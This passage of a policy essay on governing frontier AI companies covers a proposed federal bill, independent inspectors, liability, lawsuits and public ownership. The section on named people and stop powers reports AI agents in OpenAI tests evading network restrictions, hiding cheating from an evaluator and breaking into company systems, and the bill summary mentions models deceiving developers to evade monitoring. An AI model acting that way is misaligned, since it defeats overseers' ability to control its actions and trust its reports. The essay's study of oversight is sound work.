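| State laws it would block | Laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models | New duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting |
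| Expiry | Three years, unless Congress renews it | None |

The three-year expiry appears only in the draft, but people still argue about it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that in December Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a three-year block on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The block in the July bill would be narrower but permanent.

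Both texts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The July bill also requires that the harm happen in one of three ways. The model could give someone help that is not publicly available with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

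The bill goes further than European law by covering models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. They would also have to report any model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The June draft did not require this report.

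One weakness is that officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

### How licensed inspectors would work

The FRONTIER Act would create independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department to inspect the largest developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing a company's safety work. It could lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

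Each of the largest developers would choose an inspector and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The inspector would report at least every six months to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings before officials saw them. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the inspector would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate.

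The public would see a summary and a redacted copy, which the company would publish within 30 days. The company could remove trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information, but it would have to describe and justify each cut. Federal and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review cuts they thought went too far. Journalists could not get the full report through a freedom of information request.

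Inspectors would judge a company by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring benefits worth $200 billion, and the worst plausible accident would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of the accident is one in a thousand, the expected loss is:

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The model passes easily. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. The result therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and the company will usually know more about it than the inspector. The test also lets any benefit count in a model's favour but only catastrophic harm count against it. An AI companion would get credit for the enjoyment it gives people, even if they stopped seeing their friends, and that loss would not be counted.

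The bill sets no fine for rejecting an inspector's recommendations, though later regulations could make some of them compulsory. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The first order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could follow it with renewable orders of up to 90 days each. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

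This is the strongest power to stop an AI company in any of the American proposals described here, but it would belong to one politician. The president can fire the Secretary at will, and the Secretary could decline to act on the inspector's warning. The bill would also bar other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on the same grounds in any other way.

Letting companies choose their inspectors creates a conflict of interest. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars before both firms collapsed. The bill requires large developers to have simpler yearly audits, and it bans payment for these that depends on the result. It leaves most of the rules on inspectors' conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. It also protects licensed inspectors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations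 might take the job without this protection, but it makes losing a licence the main penalty for careless work.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Neither version has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two steps for the FRONTIER Act, its introduction in the House and its referral to two committees, both on 23 July. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December.

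Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan began to rewrite the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems with little human involvement.

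It would also reverse the bill's approach to the states. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by 29 November. Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult if a state law had a shorter reporting deadline but smaller fines.

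Any AI bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects the Democrat Frank Pallone to take over the main committee responsible for such bills. The new Democratic majority improves the chances of a stricter bill in the House, but Trump could still veto it.

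### Inspectors who work by agreement

Outside inspectors have started work without waiting for Congress. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Evaluators with this access are called embedded evaluators.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now had such access. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,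 though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

This access matters because outsiders who can use a model only as customers do will miss a great deal. Mehta proposes weighting each hour of testing by the tester's independence and access. For an independent tester, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour with the public version counts as 0.2. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, but they illustrate why a company's claim that outsiders tested its model for weeks can mean very little.

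None of the evaluators can stop a release. If METR concluded that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, it could tell the executives and then the public, but Anthropic could still release the model. OpenAI's safety committee can block a release, and an assessor's report could persuade it to, but the committee is part of OpenAI.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison leaves out the features that make bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who annoys it. The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally freeze a product or block a dividend. A bank takes the early questions seriously because it knows what could follow.

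Legal power is not enough either if nobody uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and it used many of its powers but never the strongest one.

### The Oversight Board as a model

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has let outsiders overrule it for longer than any other technology company. It launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about users' posts. Two of the board's members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), recommend a similar body for AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They argue that legislation is essential but too slow to be enough on its own.

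Yoshino and Lemos want a body that controls its own membership and has funding that the company cannot withdraw. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed terms, and nobody could remove them without good cause. The body would make binding decisions on some questions and recommendations on others, and would publish its reasons. The company would have to respond publicly to both the decisions and the recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos do not specify who could redact a decision.

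They also think the body needs a standard that the company cannot change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law. An AI company could instead commit itself to a document such as Anthropic's "constitution", its published principles for Claude's behaviour. The constitution currently has no enforcement mechanism.

The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and its rulings on whether to remove or restore posts were binding on Meta. Meta has adopted about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record, but the board produced that figure itself, and adopting part of a recommendation can mean very little.

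The board's binding power applies only to particular posts. It can order Meta to restore a photograph, but can only advise it to change the system that selects what a billion people see. Meta had the board for years and still ended up in its costly dispute over children's safety. An AI company could copy the arrangement faithfully and get excellent rulings on individual refusals by its chatbot, while keeping full control over how the chatbot treats everyone else. A board with power over releases or product design would be much more useful, but a company would find it much harder to accept.

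### Named people and the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues' *Who Can Say No?* focuses on the power that embedded evaluators lack. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that still makes a difference. They would ask every AI company who inside and outside it can say no, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop, which someone has used or tested, and a company that has never stopped anything should admit it.

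The first proposed measure is a written record of each important decision, completed before anyone acts on the decision. The record names the person who decided and includes any objections. The public gets a summary, from which the company can withhold details if it states why and for how long. An outside supervisor reads the full record. The names of those who objected stay with the supervisor, so that junior staff can object safely.

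The second measure is a supervisor paid from a common fund. All the companies would contribute, but an independent body would run the fund, so no company would pay its own supervisor or be able to dismiss one. The supervisor could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. A contract could create this power without a new law. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house of New York's banks used similar powers to inspect its members and suspend or expel any that failed inspection.

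Rosenbacke and colleagues' third measure is to publish two numbers for each new model: how long the company took to build it and how long an independent team took to check it. Neither number proves that a model is safe, but if checking keeps falling behind, the company is building on models that nobody has properly examined.

An incident at OpenAI shows why the delay matters. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal tests got around network restrictions, tried to hide their cheating from an evaluator, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A strict reporting deadline might not have helped, because the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour period begins only when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that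 a critical safety incident has occurred.

Companies could start publishing decision records and checking times immediately, and it would cost them little. Persuading them to accept a supervisor would be harder, because a company that accepted one alone might have to stop while its rivals carried on. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore expect the arrangement to need a law if it is to last. A supervisor whom no company can dismiss could also become careless or overcautious, the same problem Fried and Reiter found with self-appointed guardians. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that there is no final answer to who should supervise the supervisor, but a legislature can at least replace a regulator who does the job badly.

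### Why slow social harm would escape the inspectors

Law does best on the question of who can demand an answer. Voters elect most state attorneys general, so the people a mission is supposed to benefit have some influence over those who enforce the rules. Individuals have less influence. Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public could report incidents to the Commerce Department, but the department would have to review only the reports from companies. Members of the public also could not sue a developer for breaking the Act. Embedded evaluators can demand answers only because the companies agreed to let them.

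Inspection also produces much better information than a public benefit corporation's report to its shareholders, and some of the laws attach serious consequences to it. It is doubtful that either inspection or the laws would last for decades. A company might decline to renew an evaluator's contract, and a new Congress can repeal a statute, much as Hungary's parliament weakened its commissioner for future generations. But a repeal is more public than a change to a contract, which a company can make quietly.

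For anyone worried about flourishing, the standard is the weakest part of these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act covers harm only from a single incident. If a chatbot's advice contributed to one death a week for twenty years, about 1,040 people would die without any incident coming near the threshold of 50. The June draft left out the words "single incident", but even that version would not have covered a slow loss of friendship. Loneliness is not death or serious injury as these texts use the terms, and an AI companion that keeps people at home does not fall under their provisions on weapons, crime or loss of control.

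European law comes closer, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". A regulator could try to fit widespread loneliness into that definition. However, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a fairly simple chatbot may be enough to keep someone company. The code of practice concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation has much to do with companionship, and a chatbot can displace someone's friends without manipulating them.

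Embedded evaluators could study slow harm if a company let them. With access to usage records, they could follow far more people than the few hundred in Zhao and colleagues' trial, and for years instead of weeks. But the organisations embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly examine how models behave, while a loss of friendship would appear in users' lives. An Oversight Board for AI would have a different problem, because it would rule on individual cases and no single conversation causes the harm.

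The decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose might help more than any of these. If a company recorded which executive chose to make its chatbot more attached to its users, what staff warned, and why the company overruled them, a court or historian could assess that decision in 2046. The executive might have retired by then, but knowing that the record would survive could make her more careful now.

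States could also act on slow harm directly, even under the FRONTIER Act as introduced. It blocks state laws in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk, and explicitly protects laws on children's use of AI. So a state could probably require companies to pay for independent studies of how their chatbots affect adults' friendships, and to publish the results. The June draft might have blocked a law that also dictated how companies train those chatbots, because it barred states from regulating model development. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all focus on catastrophe, and none requires such a study.

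## The case for liability and public ownership

An inspector can warn a company that its model is dangerous, but the warning doesn't compensate anyone the model later harms. Liability makes the developer pay for the harm it causes, which turns an externality into a cost for the company. Public ownership and some milder proposals give people outside the company a share of its gains or a say in its decisions.

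### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people sue those who injure them. In the United States, a claimant usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this standard works badly for AI. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024), he explains that a claimant would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, refraining from building the model doesn't count as such a precaution. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, a developer could take every known precaution, hurt people anyway and owe them nothing.

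Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm without any proof of fault. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. The neighbour pays however careful he was, because the law treats using dynamite and keeping a tiger as abnormally dangerous. Courts could treat training and releasing unpredictable AI systems the same way, or a state legislature could require them to.

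Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), partly because it takes more account of benefits to others. If scientists use a model to find a cure, most of the gain goes to patients who never paid the developer. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its model did, but could charge for only some of the good, might hold back a model that would help far more people than it hurt. To deal with the problem of proof, Ramakrishnan would change negligence law so that when a model behaves much as a criminal would, a jury could hear the case without further evidence that the developer was careless.

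His argument is most convincing for everyday harms that a company can afford. When a harm costs more than the company can pay, neither rule gives the company enough reason to be careful.

### When the loss is larger than the company

Take again the invented model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion accident, an expected loss of $10 billion. Suppose its developer is worth $1 trillion. If the accident happened, the developer would go bankrupt after paying at most a tenth of the damage, so the expected loss to its owners is only:

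1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Removing this risk would be worth up to $10 billion to society, but owners who cared only about money would spend no more than $1 billion on it. They would also have no financial reason to care whether the accident cost $10 trillion or $100 trillion, as Weil observes in his Noema essay.

Weil would charge the company before a catastrophe happens. Courts can already award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts award them when a model causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk of harm too large to compensate. If an AI agent escaped its controls and shut down a hospital's computers for a day, the company would pay for the damage and for the risk of a far worse escape.

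In the invented example, ordinary liability leaves $9 billion of the expected loss uncovered. If a model of this kind has a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss that ends in court, the punitive damages needed to cover the gap are:

$9 billion ÷ 1/10 = $90 billion

The company could pay that. But if the chance of a near miss is only 1 in 500, the same calculation gives $4.5 trillion, which would again bankrupt the company. Weil concedes that his framework would work poorly if companies expected few such warnings.

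Weil also worries that companies might prevent near misses without reducing the larger danger. For example, a developer could train its agents never to touch a hospital without making them any easier to control. He would therefore base damages largely on how much the precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Judges would have to settle some difficult technical questions to work that out.

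Current law is another obstacle. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on a disaster that didn't happen. Courts also can't announce a rule before a case arises. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route.

### Insurers as gatekeepers

A legislature could also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Weil favors this idea because a developer could not train or release a model until an insurer agreed to sell it an affordable policy. Executives who thought the danger was exaggerated would still have to convince the insurer, which would lose money if they were wrong.

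No insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests adding catastrophe bonds, which raise money from investors who lose it if a specified disaster occurs, and making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer can't. But five companies worth $1 trillion each could pay only half of the $10 trillion.

Private markets cannot insure against some risks, because nobody would be left to file a claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums according to the risk. These premiums would work like a tax on risk, since a company would pay them whether or not anyone could ever sue. The government would still have to estimate the probability of disaster, which is as hard for an insurer as for an inspector.

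Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. *Acting with AI* (2026) raises this objection and argues that liability should depend partly on whether a developer had verified the limits on its system.

Ramakrishnan raises a more worrying objection to liability in general. Claimants can use a developer's internal memo about a danger as evidence, so developers have a reason not to investigate or disclose what their models might do. He therefore thinks government bodies or neutral experts must also have the power to check that developers look for risks. In an earlier article, he and two co-authors called tort law a gap-filler until such regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagreed because liability deals directly with the harm that developers impose on others. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger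 for slow harms, because a company that never studies its users' friendships has no damaging results to hand over in court unless a law requires the study.

### The lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT

Families are already suing AI companies under existing law. In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam to take his own life. OpenAI denies that the chatbot caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts years before he used it.

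In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, summarised eight of them, five of which concern deaths. More have followed. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes a suit filed on 27 October by the parents of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping the drug that controlled her seizures. She had told the chatbot she was concerned about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI replied that the model was an old version it had since withdrawn.

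None of the death cases against OpenAI appears to have reached a jury. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. But Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows that the ruling was about whether the suit could run alongside a related one in state court. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a similar case against Character.AI's developer survived an early challenge and then settled, so the court never decided whether a chatbot is a "product" under product liability law.

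These cases are much closer to the failed brakes than to the lost friendships. Each has a victim and a date, and the chat records show exactly what the product told the person who died. If the families win, developers will have a strong reason to prevent sudden, traceable harm.

State governments have made broader claims. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. Their main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human feeling make users dependent on it, and some mention damage to critical thinking. These harms develop slowly, and states have already won money for similar ones.

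### Why slow harm is hard to sue over

A class action can combine claims that are too small to bring alone. If a chatbot deprived each of 100 million users of companionship worth $50, they could sue together for $5 billion. But they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the loss, and they might also have to prove a physical injury. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had fostered addiction, because New York law requires a physical injury in product liability cases.

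Delay weakens liability even when a company expects to lose in court. Executives who discount the future at 8% a year would treat a $10 billion judgment thirty years away as a cost of about $1 billion today:

$10 billion ÷ 1.08³⁰ ≈ $1 billion

### The price Meta paid

Meta's child-safety settlement of August 2026 came closer than any other court case to putting a price on a slow social harm. Dozens of states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children, hidden the damage and collected young children's data unlawfully. Meta denied the allegations but settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories about a week after a trial began in California. It also made a separate $1 billion deal with Texas. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports that Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought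 the terms were too weak.

The states avoided most of the difficulties an individual would face. Their case relied heavily on consumer protection law, so they could focus on what Meta had built and what it had told the public. They also alleged that Meta's own research linked Instagram to depression and anxiety among young people. As Ramakrishnan argues, a company that had never done the research would have been harder to sue.

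The headline figure of $18 billion overstates what Meta must pay. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) puts the guaranteed part of the main settlement at $12.19 billion over ten years. Even the full $18 billion would be $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta says teenagers bring in less than 1% of its revenue (Mekelburg, Griffin and Levine, *Meta's campaign on teen safeguards puts TikTok, YouTube, Snap on back foot*). If so, Meta could pay about as much each year as it earns from teenagers. The settlement is therefore expensive relative to Meta's teen business, but the company can easily afford it. Its shares rose about 1% that day.

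The $18 billion Meta agreed to pay reflects bargaining more than any measurement of harm. Schwartz reports in *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal* that the four states in the trial had sought a combined total of roughly $200 billion. Adults who lost time or friendships to the same apps get nothing from the deal.

The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers and offer them a feed that doesn't use their personal data. An independent auditor will have access to staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but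 the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

The settlement also addresses the fear of acting alone. Meta pays the remaining $5 billion or so, and the daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar limits and payments. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok soon made a similar deal with Alabama, agreeing to pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

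AI companies say they can't slow down unless their rivals do, so they might find such a clause attractive. The danger is that the first company to settle helps write the rules for the others. The L.A. Times' *Teen-safety settlement is Meta's shrewd move to hurt competitors* (2026) points out that videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count towards the limit. That exemption is of little use to TikTok, the rival Meta fears most.

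A settlement sets no legal precedent, so the cases that Meta lost may matter more. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google for harm to one girl's mental health. In June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict on the grounds that the companies were liable for how they designed their products, not for what other people posted, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. New Mexico won more than $900 million in its own case against Meta. Meta is challenging both results. If they stand, a state could more easily argue that a chatbot's clinginess is a design choice for which its developer is liable.

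Even so, the states began investigating Meta in 2021, eleven years after Instagram launched, and settled five years later, by which time a generation of teenagers had grown up.

### Giving the public a share of the gains

Liability does not help if AI makes a few companies enormously rich without injuring anyone. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause for that situation in 2020. A company would promise in advance to give away part of any profit so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain it. The clause would measure profit as a share of world economic output.

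Suppose a company promised 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output were $120 trillion, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away:

20% × ($2 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = $160 billion

Under the clause, a company with a profit of $1 trillion would owe nothing. This makes the clause easy to sign early on, when nobody knows which company will succeed. But a company could stay below the threshold by spending its revenue on more computers, and the clause would give the public no say in what it built with them.

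A public equity fund would own shares on everyone's behalf. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a fund that would make payments to citizens and receive shares from large companies worth 2.5% of their market value each year. A company worth $1.5 trillion would transfer $37.5 billion in shares in the first year. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 22% of the company after ten years. Unlike the recipients of a Windfall Clause, the fund could also vote as a shareholder.

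### Giving the public a share of control

Other proposals focus on who controls the companies. Andrew Kassoy, who co-founded the nonprofit behind the B Corp certificate for socially responsible companies, would require every AI company to become a benefit corporation. That alone would change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already are benefit corporations. Kassoy accepts that the legal form is not enough if no shareholder will enforce it. In ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist*, he suggests adding a trust with a legal duty to vote its shares in the public interest, and performance standards written by someone other than the companies. The independent standards would be the larger change, since Delaware lets a public benefit corporation's board choose its own.

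Kelly (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?*, recommends "mission shares", which carry extra votes and are never for sale. A team of mission stewards would hold these shares and a majority of board seats. Anthropic's later structure has some of these features. But Kelly's stewards, like Anthropic's trustees, raise the question of who can remove them if they do the job badly.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* would give votes to the people a company affects. German companies already reserve board seats for workers, and the biotech firm Ginkgo Bioworks gave its employees shares with ten times the usual votes. *Shared Code* warns that employees may not act in the public interest when they have a lot of money at stake, as many OpenAI employees did in 2023. It therefore also suggests a rotating council of experts and ordinary citizens, which could advise the company, make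 binding decisions or hold a seat on its board. Another option is a "golden share", which would let an outside organisation stop the company if it broke a specified part of its mission.

A citizens' council would be better suited to dealing with harm that builds slowly than most of the bodies described so far. Its members could ask whether a chatbot was good for people without waiting for an injury or a broken rule. They would still need evidence from the company, and the other directors could outvote them if they held only one of seven board seats.

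### Who can enforce the promises already made

AI companies and their founders have already promised very large sums to public causes. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its Foundation, which kept a 26% stake after the restructuring, would start by committing $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. Anthropic's founders pledged 80% of their equity, a pledge worth about $113 billion at the company's listing price.

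| Promise | What the public would get | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A share of extreme profits | A recipient or other party named in the contract |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Charitable spending | State attorneys general, who protect charitable property |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Gifts to charitable causes | Probably nobody, unless a founder has made a binding promise to a particular charity |
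| Public equity fund | Payments or public services | Voters, through the legislature |

The founders' pledge covers their Anthropic equity, not all their wealth. They may well keep the pledge, and backing out of such a large public promise would be embarrassing. But companies have backed away from public commitments before. Menter (2026) notes in *Beyond Statements* that America's largest corporations promised nearly $50 billion for racial equity in 2020, and that by 2024 Walmart, Amazon and Meta were reversing the diversity commitments they had made then.

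The pledge is also in some tension with the founders' control of Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that a founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC. If gifts to charity count as sales under that rule, founders who want to keep their votes will have a reason to give later.

The Foundation's spending is more secure because the stake already belongs to a charity. Neither arrangement lets the public choose the causes, and a large gift to medical research would not help people whom the company's products had made lonelier.

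### When the public owner also wants growth

Public ownership could make people less willing to restrain AI. A government that pays pensions out of OpenAI's profits would lose revenue if it delayed a model, and voters who received a yearly cheque might object to any rule that reduced it. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, which gives them a personal reason to favour drilling. The OpenAI Foundation's directors face the same temptation to put revenue ahead of restraint.

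The best reply is that the public also suffers the harm. The hypothetical takeover of the clean company was worth an extra $10 million to the owners and did $30 million of damage to other people. A public fund with 20% of the shares would gain $2 million. If all the damage fell on the citizens the fund served, they would lose $28 million overall, so a fund that considered all their interests would refuse the bid. But a fund whose managers had to maximise its returns would count only the $2 million and accept, so the fund's mandate matters more than the size of its stake.

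A government could also give the dividends to one body and a veto to another that earns nothing from the shares. The body with the veto would then gain nothing by approving a dangerous release. Profit caps were an earlier attempt to weaken the profit motive, but they create odd incentives that this separation would avoid.

### How the two remedies answer the five questions

Liability gives injured people and state officials the right to demand an answer from a company, which few of them have under company law. It gives no such right to people not yet born. Public ownership could include everyone, but citizens would usually act through a fund manager or a minister, so most could hold the company to account only by voting at the next election.

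Strict liability has the simplest standard, since the claimant needs to prove only that the activity caused the harm. That standard works for a death but hardly at all for a decline in friendship. A public fund applies whatever standard its mandate sets, and financial return is the easiest one to write and check. Only the citizens' council could easily judge a company by whether people's lives were going well, but its members would probably disagree about what that meant.

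Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents, so liability often produces better information than an annual report, if the documents exist. A fund with a few percent of the shares would learn roughly what other investors learn. To see more, it would need a board seat or a special legal right.

The consequences of liability can be serious, but they stop growing once a company is bankrupt. A shareholder's power depends on its votes, and Anthropic's founders could outvote even a fund that owned every Class A share. A law that created a public fund would have to change that voting structure to give the public any control over the company, even if the fund owned much of it.

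Tort law is the more durable remedy because it needs no renewal and applies to new technologies without a new statute. But legislatures can limit it, and a successful claim is worth little if the company no longer exists. A public fund that owned shares in all the companies could outlast any one of them. Voters who received its payments would defend it, but their reluctance to give up the money would also make it harder to restrain the companies that earned it.

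## The case against new duties

Many people think AI companies need no new duties, or far fewer than these remedies would create. Some of their reasons conflict. An economist who wants companies to pursue only profit may still favour strict laws, while an official who wants to outbuild China may oppose any law that slows American companies.

### Friedman's case for profit within the law

Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that managers work for a company's owners. When a manager spends more on a social cause than the law requires, the money comes from shareholders through lower profits, from customers through higher prices or from employees through lower wages. Friedman compared this to a tax and objected that nobody had elected the manager to impose it. He thought managers should make as much money as they could while obeying the law and avoiding deception and fraud.

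Friedman accepted that people could set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital. His argument is therefore weaker against Anthropic, whose investors knew its mission when they bought shares, than against proposals to make every AI company a benefit corporation.

The usual reply is that a company can profit legally and still leave society worse off, as in the hypothetical takeover of the clean company. Friedman could answer that legislators should change the law, but companies also influence legislators. In August 2025, for example, a political group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

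A new law may also come too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can stop the decision beforehand.

### Bebchuk and Tallarita on serving everyone

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that making managers answer to everyone leaves them accountable to no one. A director who may weigh the interests of shareholders, workers, customers and the public can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever group it helped. Shareholders then find it harder to show that she did her job badly, and the other groups still can't remove her. Bebchuk and Tallarita also warned that companies' promises to serve everyone could weaken support for laws that would protect people better.

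With Kobi Kastiel, they later studied more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms in states that let directors consider workers and communities. The directors won gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but did very little to protect anyone else. Shareholders had elected those directors, so the study can't show how directors chosen by a trust would behave.

This is a good argument against relying on a board's duty to balance competing interests, but it supports precise rules from outside the company. A regulator can check whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours much more easily than whether its board gave humanity enough weight.

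### What delay could cost

Advocates of rapid development worry about the people AI could help if it arrived sooner. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he also takes seriously the harm that delay could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

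About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI will eventually prevent a third of these deaths, and that a new law delays it by one year. The delay costs 20 million lives. If the law also makes a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people less likely, it saves more lives than it costs as long as it lowers the probability by more than:

20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points

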